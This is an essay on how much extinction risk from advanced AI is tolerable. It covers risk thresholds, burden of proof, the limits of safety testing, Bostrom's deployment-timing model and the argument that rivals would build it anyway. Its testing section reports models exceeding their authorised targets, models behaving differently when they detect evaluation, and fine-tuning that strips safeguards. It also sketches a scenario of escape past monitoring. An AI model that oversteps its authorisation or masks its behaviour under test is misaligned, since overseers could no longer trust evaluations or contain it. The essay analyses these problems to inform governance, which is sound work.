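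Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, extends this reasoning to AI. If people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, he argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He has also asked companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, as Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Some of the researchers quoted earlier consider a 10% risk over a decade realistic, which is about 1% a year, or a million times that limit. Russell's limit for extinction is, if anything, lenient, because it is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, while extinction would kill a million times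 as many people as a meltdown that killed 8,000.

Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the atomic bomb project, said in 1959 that he had approved the Trinity nuclear test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate their own "Compton constant", the probability that they lose control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying that it is not enough for them to "feel good about it".

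| Accepted risk | Origin | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, once | Aaronson | 160 million |
| 0.28%, once | *The Economics of p(doom)* | 22.4 million |
| One in three million, once | Compton, for the Trinity test | About 2,700 |
| One in 100 million to one in a billion, each year | Russell | 8 to 80 a year |

Aviation and nuclear power are better models for the duty than a Faust parameter, because their regulators had to decide how much risk a company may impose on strangers in return for something useful. Their risk limits can't automatically be applied to AI, because AI might bring larger benefits than a power station. Setting a limit for AI is a political choice as much as a technical one, and Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should make it through a democratically legitimate process, as happens in aviation, rather than leave it to individual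 companies.

### Why a limit for each model is not enough

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one model at a time. If Sam Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably do so again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his competitors may do the same with their models. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is

0.98ⁿ.

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would be 82% after 10 releases and 49.3% after 35, making extinction more likely than survival. The leading companies together could release that many models within a few years.

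The releases might not be independent. Suppose the 2% is the chance that a training method common to all the companies produces hostile systems. If the first powerful system is harmless, the next ones probably will be too, and the total risk stays near 2%. But later systems will be more capable, so the risk could just as well grow with each release. A hostile system might also behave well until it was strong enough to overpower humans, so a few harmless early releases would prove little.

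Developers often look instead at marginal risk, meaning how much danger a new model adds to what already exists. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a freely downloadable model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Marginal risk makes less sense for systems that might act on their own, because each additional system is another chance of disaster. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) add in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which every model looks about as safe as the last while the total danger keeps rising.

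A limit therefore has to cover all developers and all the years in which they release such systems. An annual limit alone can mislead, since a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century. Once regulators have set a total, they can divide it like a budget. If society accepts 2% in all and expects 35 dangerous releases, each may carry a risk of

1 − 0.98^(1/35) ≈ 0.058%,

or about one in 1,700.

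Aviation regulators arrived at their one-in-a-billion figure in a similar way. They started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's own systems, and assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways. They then divided the resulting one in ten million equally among those kinds of failure, which allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

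With AI, rival companies would have to share the budget, and every way of dividing it has a drawback. If each company received an equal share, a company could gain by splitting itself in two. Allocating the budget first come, first served would encourage companies to rush. An auction would favour the richest company, though it would make risk expensive. A regulator could instead give priority to the systems with the greatest public benefit and keep part of the budget in reserve for unforeseen systems.

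### From a risk threshold to a decision

Nobody can read the probability of extinction off a finished model. Koessler and colleagues therefore connect the risk that society tolerates to things that a developer can test. Their approach has four steps:

1. **Risk threshold.** A regulator, or for now the company, states how likely a particular harm may be.
2. **Risk model.** Experts describe the chain of events that could lead to the harm and estimate the probability of each link.
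3. **Capability threshold.** From the risk model, they work out which abilities would push the risk above the limit.
4. **Safeguards.** If tests show that a model has those abilities, the developer must add safeguards that bring the risk back below the limit, or withhold the model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The limit is one in a million, and the risk model has three links: a system tries to escape its developer's control, monitoring fails to stop it, and it goes on to kill everyone. Experts conclude that for a system able to break into well-defended computer networks, the first and last links each have a probability of 1 in 100. That ability is the capability threshold. A developer whose model has it may deploy the model only if monitoring would fail at most once in 100 attempts, because 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

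Campos and colleagues, who propose a similar method, note that any two of tolerable risk, capability and strength of safeguards determine the third. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice developers can mostly only limit capability. They suggest using structured surveys of experts to estimate how the three quantities are related. Experts could, for example, estimate which hacking task a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points.

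A developer could also skip the capability threshold and compare a model's estimated risk directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider this more principled, since the risk is what people care about. Capability tests show mainly that a harm is possible, while the danger also depends on who can use the model and for what. A number would also let outsiders compare AI with other industries and notice when a company relaxes its standards. Both are hard to do with "appropriate" or "acceptable" levels of risk, the terms *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found in one company's framework. That framework also had no criterion for misalignment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), some companies' frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds.

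A numerical threshold is not enough if it doesn't measure the probability of harm. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that xAI's criterion for deployment was once a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, and that the company later replaced this criterion with general wording about acceptable risk. A model's rate of lying on one test is easy to measure, but it is not the probability that the model will cause harm.

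The main argument against using risk estimates directly is that they are unreliable. If each of the three probabilities in the example were ten times too low, the overall estimate would be a thousand times too low. A company that wanted to release a model could also adjust one assumption until the estimate fell below the limit, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

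This compromise works best for harms such as cybercrime, where experts can study most of the steps that lead to harm. For extinction, the last step is the least understood, so a capability threshold has all the uncertainty of the estimate it is based on. The threshold is easier to apply, but it does not measure the risk itself.

### Who has to produce the evidence

A risk threshold is of little use without a rule for what happens when the evidence is unclear. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, criticises company policies that let development continue until auditors show that a model is dangerous. Such policies treat a system as safe until someone proves otherwise, the reverse of normal practice in high-risk industries. They also defeat their own purpose if the danger is extinction, because the proof might come only when the catastrophe does. Miotti and Häggström both put the burden of proof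 on developers.

There are other good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer has the model, the training data and the staff who understand them, while outsiders depend on whatever access the company grants. The developer also creates the risk and profits from the release. If a company wrongly holds back a safe system, people may lose a great deal in the meantime, but the company can still release it later. Nobody can correct the release of a system that kills everyone.

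Aaronson leaned the other way in 2023. He noted that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed none of them. He suggested that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least a tiny fraction of the harm that people accept from cars and power saws. This was reasonable for the chatbots of the time, but they were too weak to overpower humanity, so their safety record is no evidence about systems that could.

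The duty requires developers to show that their systems are unlikely enough to kill everyone. It doesn't require proof that this is impossible, so the common objection that nobody can prove a negative doesn't apply. Aircraft manufacturers likewise use analysis, tests and flying experience to show that catastrophic failures will be rare enough, without proving that a plane cannot crash. Developers of weak AI systems can meet the burden fairly easily, because a system that can't carry out a long plan or break into computers cannot kill everyone, whatever its goals.

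The objection is much stronger for powerful systems. Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to show that such a system is safe. Until they do, requiring developers to show it amounts to a ban.

In his post, Aaronson warns against standards that nobody can meet. In his account, opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s kept driving up its cost, on the principle that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. The world burned more fossil fuels instead, which harmed the climate. The comparison is a good reason not to impose the burden of proof on every AI product. It is less persuasive for systems that might kill everyone, since even the worst reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed. Miotti's proposal reflects this distinction by requiring evidence of safety only from developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computing power,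 which would exempt most AI development.

### What safety tests can and cannot show

Most of the evidence developers offer comes from tests before release. These tests can provide strong evidence that a system is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

Testers can only try a finite number of situations. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that testers see no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a limit *L*, they need about 3/*L* runs without a failure. That is 3,000 runs for a limit of one in a thousand and 300 million for one in 100 million, and the runs must all be representative of real use. Even then, testers would only have measured the failures they knew how to look for. They can't test for extinction itself, so they have to test for warning signs.

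After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor in none. This is an improvement, but if the test had consisted of 1,000 runs, the result would still have been compatible with a true failure rate of 0.3%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety, cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

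People also change models after testing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes studies in which researchers removed a model's safeguards, for as little as $200, by training it further on a few harmful examples. Other researchers found that giving models new tools and supporting software could create dangerous abilities that the original models lacked.

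A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports. The later Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much of this awareness that Apollo could not meaningfully assess its alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*. In November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the problem as growing for frontier models. More realistic tests would help, but Häggström objects that the procedure is circular, because testers can trust the results only if the model has no ability or inclination to deceive them, which is part of what the tests are meant to establish.

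Finally, testers have to run a system to test it. Häggström gives the example of a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people. The company would need to know this before letting its staff talk to the model, but it can only find out by having them talk to it. Sealed computers offer some protection, though the break-ins of July 2026 showed how they can fail. The Centre for Future Generations adds that once a dangerous model exists, someone may steal it or release it by accident, even if the developer decides never to deploy it.

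Developers now rely heavily on judgement to assess risk, as their own reports show. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so well on many tests of dangerous abilities that the company could no longer use those tests to rule the abilities out, and it has moved from strict capability thresholds towards overall assessments, as the summary *RSP Evaluations* explains. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change. But without numbers, nobody can tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, so nobody can tell whether the risk is below any of the limits proposed above.

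### Deciding without a credible probability

Experts' estimates of the risk are rough judgements that differ enormously, and it could take a long time for regulators to see them agree. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls any number a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

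Disagreement about the size of the risk sometimes makes no difference to the decision. If a regulator finds estimates between 0.1% and 20% credible and the limit is one in a million, every estimate exceeds the limit, and the regulator can refuse permission without choosing among them. If the limit were 2%, the regulator would have to choose. A regulator can therefore apply a strict limit with less precise estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that many existing frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", and that classification would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a large margin.

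If some credible estimates of the risk fall below the limit and others above it, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the risk is low enough and can't, it is not allowed to deploy the system. The regulator only has to claim that the required evidence is missing, not that the system is dangerous.

Regulators may also want to compare several options, but Ziosi and colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to quantify. They describe an alternative from climate and disaster planning called robust decision making. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them, rather than the one that does best in the future they think most likely. For an AI model, the options might be full release, access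 for a few hospitals and laboratories, or a year's delay. In one future the model is safe, in another it has hidden goals, and in a third a competitor releases something similar within months. Full release may be best in the first future and fatal in the second, while limited access might do tolerably well in all three. Someone still has to decide which futures are plausible, and the method is largely untested for frontier AI.

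A regulator can also make rules about things inspectors can check. The Centre for Future Generations suggests defining kinds of systems that are too risky to build. For other systems, a regulator could allow use in stages, with a few users at first and more only after a period without serious incidents. Staged release limits the harm from ordinary mistakes, but it protects against extinction only while people can still switch the system off.

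## Could the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk?

If a developer withholds a system, people lose whatever good it would have done. Superintelligence might find cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and even ageing, in which case each year of delay could mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. This is the most serious argument against the duty, and Nick Bostrom has developed it in the most detail.

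People who want to halt AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks risky surgery is a better comparison. Someone playing Russian roulette can avoid the danger by putting down the gun, but a patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live without an operation. Her risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation is much more dangerous on the day, but if she survives it she gains many healthy years. Whether and when she should have it depends on how long she would live without it and whether a better surgeon might soon become available.

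Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position, because everyone alive today will die unless medicine changes radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

### How much risk a longer life could justify

Suppose that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such young people die each year, and at that constant rate a person could expect to live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If deployment has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

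(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom's general version is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the yearly death rate with it, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so here *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

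Such high limits depend on a huge gain in lifespan. In a reply to readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still higher than most of the extinction risk estimates quoted earlier.

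The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which several readers doubted. If only 1% of people got it, average life expectancy after a successful deployment would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, and the limit would fall to 25%. Hansson's fairness criterion rules out this kind of unequal exchange, in which the other 99% would risk their lives and gain nothing.

### When to deploy

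Developers can also wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom's second model assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. It also assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes.

If a system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting one year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. A person with a 2.5% chance of dying during that year should wait, because half the time the system would have killed her anyway, so waiting lowers her chance of a very long life by only about 1.25 points. As the risk falls, the gain from waiting another year shrinks and the loss grows. At a risk of about 19%, both are roughly 2 points, and the system should be deployed.

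In general, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls (about 0.105 if a tenth disappears each year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends deploying at once. The table gives Bostrom's results for three levels of initial risk. The last column, which follows from the same formula, gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

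| Share of the risk removed each year | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

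If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the system becomes fairly safe within two years and there is no reason to wait longer. If research removes none of it, people die during the delay and the system is no safer at the end. The longest delays make sense when progress is intermediate to slow, because waiting still reduces the risk but the work takes many years.

Bostrom says that refinements to the model shift these delays without overturning the basic result. This is roughly true when research removes 10% of the risk each year, but not when progress is slow. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay stays between about 7 and 11 years. With the same initial risk and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to deploy at once. The best delay becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, zero again if life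 after deployment would also be twice as good, and 4.4 years if extra years are also worth a little less the more of them a person already has. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is right, so the model gives little guidance if safety research turns out to be slow.

The rate of progress may also change over time. Researchers can study only weaker systems until a superintelligent one exists. They can then test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress in the first months, followed by slower gains. If so, a short pause just before deployment improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier, and the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards superintelligence and then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it.

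The second half of this advice is close to the duty, but the pauses are short. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers already have the system, its initial risk is 50%, and the best pause is 1.3 years. At the rates of progress he assumes, that pause would reduce the risk only to about 26%. The model also leaves out any harm a finished system could do while researchers study it before deployment. The break-ins during tests in July 2026 are a reason to think such harm is possible. And if researchers used the system to help with safety work, that would already be internal deployment, which the duty forbids while the risk is significant.

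### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. If superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, delaying it by a day would lead to as many expected deaths as a 1 in 47,000 risk of killing everyone. This is a strong objection to very strict limits. A developer that spent an extra year reducing the risk from one in a million to Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, but the delay might lead to 62 million deaths.

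By the same arithmetic, waiting is better when the risk is larger. A year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Reducing a 10% risk to 9% saves 80 million lives in expectation, more than the 62 million lost during the delay, but reducing a 5% risk to 4.5% saves only 40 million. However, 62 million is the maximum loss, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from the first day. In practice, new treatments need testing and take time to reach everyone. If superintelligence would have prevented only half of that year's deaths, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough to justify the delay.

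The timing model overstates the current harm of waiting about threefold, because it assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year rather than 62 million. Bostrom uses that rate because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but in reality most people alive today are likely to die decades from now. With today's death rate of 0.8% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait until the risk is about 6%, rather than 19%. If the risk started at 50%, the wait would be about 20 years instead of 9. This correction goes somewhat too far, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the model is still biased towards deploying early.

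### Future people

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, in line with the person-affecting view, and says he is leaving future generations for later work. But if we also count the 10¹⁶ future lives in his earlier estimate, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, far more than people alive today could lose from any delay.

Even moderate concern for future generations also changes the result. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated its model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at deployment would be 6% instead of 19%.

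Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked extinction for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had done so. Under the simple model, a medieval kingdom with a life expectancy of 40 years should have accepted a 95% risk of human extinction for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years. A defender of the person-affecting view may accept this conclusion, but anyone who thinks such a gamble would have been terribly wrong has a reason to doubt that only existing people count.

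Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one member of a "moral parliament", which gives ethical theories votes according to how plausible they are, and he thinks working out what each theory implies is useful. In earlier papers he did the same for the opposite view, which gives full weight to future people.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the passage where Bostrom limits his analysis in this way a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as the result of only one perspective, while policymakers may still take the paper as a guide. This is partly unfair, since philosophers often examine one consideration at a time, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also says, without that qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy,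 which a reader could easily take as a verdict on what humanity should do.

### What existing people want

The model may also be a poor guide to what people alive now want, because it includes only how long and how well they live. Jan Kulveit, who commented on the online version, pointed out that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

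If Häggström is right about this, people are probably not thinking only of their own lifespan. Someone who would refuse to take a 1% risk of death for 1,400 years of healthy life must value those years hardly more than the 40 they already expect. That would be a strange preference if they were considering an operation that affected only them, but it makes more sense if the same 1% risk included the death of their children and the end of human history.

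Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents want to delay superintelligence for the sake of their grandchildren and the young want it sooner for the sake of their grandparents. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better. But he sets aside for a separate analysis the wish that humanity should continue, which may be the preference that matters most.

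Even people who cared only about their own lives would disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose again that superintelligence would add 20 years to each life. A person with 60 years left would benefit if the risk were below 20/80, or 25%, and a person with 10 years left would benefit if it were below 20/30, or 67%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date. Policies that give extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour deploying sooner. This is an important point against the duty, because most leading developers and their critics are not among the people who would lose most by waiting.

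The comparison with surgery is weaker because a patient chooses for herself and her operation kills nobody else. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes the risk. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that one can analyse the options without deciding who should choose. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it doesn't entitle a developer to choose for everyone.

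### Other ways to save lives

The argument is strongest if superintelligence is the only hope for people alive today. Bostrom does consider what would happen if medicine improved without it. If researchers were going to slow ageing by 90% within five years, for example, waiting 50 years for safer AI would be no worse for people than waiting less than 10 years is now. But as one reader complained, he never estimates how likely such progress is, though he models safety research in great detail. In his reply, Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait. He added that it had been slow so far, but that less powerful AI might speed it up.

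The duty would still let developers use AI to design drugs or plan clinical trials, as long as the system was too limited to take over. Each life saved this way reduces the benefit of hurrying towards superintelligence. The duty would lead to the most deaths if dangerous systems were the only ones that could find the cures, but nobody has shown that they are.

### Would the same reasoning allow mass killing?

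One reader responded to a footnote in which Bostrom suggests that the probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Average life expectancy in both cases is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so both pass the test. Yet hardly anyone would think it permissible to kill 7.8 billion people for the benefit of 240 million. The reader added that the gamble is even worse than the certain killing if the future matters at all, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

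Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress. Finally, he noted that the mass killing would leave a few people with very long lives and everyone else dead, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

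The first reply is correct, but it means that the 97% limit cannot show that a deployment is permissible. The second may help justify a government's decision not to intervene. It does much less to justify a developer's decision to deploy, because a company that knowingly deploys a deadly system does more than allow progress. As for inequality, it would be odd to prefer that everyone dies merely because nobody would then be better off than anyone else.

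### Wealth and longer lives

AI could also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, studied how much danger that would justify. In the simplest model in Jones's 2023 working paper, a society can use an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption, meaning what people can spend on themselves, by about 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones made these risk figures up to show how the trade-off works. The society should stop when

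*v* = *g*/*δ* = 10%/1% = 10,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An American typically consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at around $250,000, so *v* is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose by dying.

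The answer depends on how quickly this happens. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption and reaches 10 when people are e⁴, or about 55, times richer. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that even infinite wealth could add only a limited amount of well-being, the society should stop much sooner. On one common assumption, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio would be 5, and the society should not use the AI at all because *v* is already 6.

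The result changes if AI also lengthens lives. In a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones reported that even cautious people who would accept a risk of at most 2% for the sake of wealth would accept about 25% if AI halved death rates. This is because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. So the case for taking a large risk rests mainly on medicine, and wealth alone is a poor justification for endangering everyone. The objections about consent and future people apply here too, because the calculation counts a death caused by AI the same as a death from cancer.

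Jones also found that purely selfish people should want to spend heavily on making AI safer. American economists often value preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best amount to spend averaged about 8% of GDP, although in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did too little to reduce it.

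Even if Bostrom's reasoning is right, the benefits of superintelligence don't justify every risk. If a developer could remove much of the danger with a few months of work, most patients would still get their cures, only a little later. To justify deploying without that work, the developer would have to show that more people would die from the delay than the extra safety would save, and could not simply point to everything superintelligence might achieve.

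## Is a developer excused if others would build it anyway?

A company that withholds a dangerous system cannot make its rivals do the same. Some developers conclude that if they stepped aside, somebody else would take their place. According to this replaceability argument, a developer that held back alone would lose its influence and make nobody safer.

1. If a developer withholds a system that might kill everyone, a rival will soon deploy one that is at least as dangerous.
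2. So withholding the system saves nobody.
3. The developer would also lose the revenue, staff and frontier models that allow it to make AI safer.
4. Therefore the developer may deploy the system.

Anthropic uses this reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, to explain why it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the company writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also fears that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, which is a problem of rivalry between states as well as companies.

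In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the stronger claim that a careful company can reduce the whole industry's risk below what it would be if the company didn't exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and good practices attract staff whom rivals also want. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

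A developer has a positive reason to take part if doing so makes everyone safer, but at most an excuse if abstaining would make no difference.

### Responsibility for one's own act

Suppose two gangs each plan to poison a town's water. A third gang can't justify poisoning it first by saying that its poison is slightly less deadly. Each gang would be acting wrongly, whatever the others would have done. Likewise, a company that deploys a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone wrongs the people it endangers, even if a rival would have exposed them to a 20% chance.

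Defenders of the companies object that a poisoner means to kill, while a careful developer is trying to prevent deaths. They prefer a comparison with risky surgery, like Bostrom's, but the public, who would be the patient, has not consented either.

Still, lack of consent matters less here than it did when the developer was offering wealth or convenience. If a company lowered everyone's risk of death from 20% to 15%, each person would have a reason to want it to go ahead, including the farmer who never uses AI. A contractualist who judges ex ante could justify the deployment to each of them. The case for an exception therefore depends on whether the company lowers the total risk, and as the one asking for the exception, the company should have to show that it does.

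Developers also have reason to follow a simple rule against building anything that could kill everyone, even when a calculation seems to favour breaking it, because people who are under pressure and have a lot to gain often miscalculate and rarely foresee how others will react. Those who defend building anyway reply that rules made for ordinary life may not suit a situation in which everyone might die whatever one company does. Many people who hate nuclear weapons, for example, do not think that one country should give them up while its enemies keep theirs. However, nuclear weapons protect a country by deterring attacks, whereas a company's dangerous AI does not prevent a rival's AI from escaping control, and it adds a second system that might escape.

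A developer could make its position more defensible by telling the public plainly that its product might kill everyone and asking governments to stop it along with all its rivals. The public would then have a real chance to refuse. The excuse that others would build it anyway must also no longer apply if the rivals stop. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because he thinks AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits and his confidence in safety, and what rivals would do adds little to it.

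### Does joining the race lower the risk?

The following example uses invented numbers. If a firm abstains, a rival builds a superintelligent system with a 20% risk of killing everyone. If the firm joins the race, it has an even chance of building such a system first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 15%. But an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If the firm joins, the total risk is

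0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 20% + 3% = 20.5%.

So the firm should abstain, even though it is the safer builder. In general, joining lowers the risk only if

*w* × (*r* − *s*) > *a*,

where *w* is the firm's chance of being first, *r* is the risk from the rival's system, *s* is the risk from its own, and *a* is the risk added by the faster race. Here the left side is 2.5 points and the right side is 3. With figures this close, small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer.

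| Assumption changed | Risk if the firm abstains | Risk if it joins | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20.5% | Abstain |
| The faster race adds only 1 point | 20% | 18.5% | Join |
| The firm has a 70% chance of being first | 20% | 19.5% | Join |
| The firm's example lowers the rival's risk to 18% | 20% | 19.5% | Join |
| The firm's own system really carries an 18% risk | 20% | 22% | Abstain |
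| If the firm abstains, there is a 10% chance that nobody builds the system | 18% | 20.5% | Abstain |
| Whoever loses the race deploys its system later anyway | 20% | 35% | Abstain |

Amodei's Race to the Top corresponds to the fourth row, in which the firm makes its rival safer. With these numbers, the firm should join if its example lowers the rival's risk by more than one percentage point.

The last row matters most because the rival may deploy its system even if the firm deploys first, whereas the replaceability argument usually compares one dangerous system with another. If the two risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving both systems is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, so the risk is 32% before counting the extra 3 points. Being the safer builder helps only if the firm's system prevents the rival's from doing harm, or if what the firm learns makes the rival's system safer. Amodei expects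 well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, but the firm would have to show that this protection outweighs the danger its own system adds.

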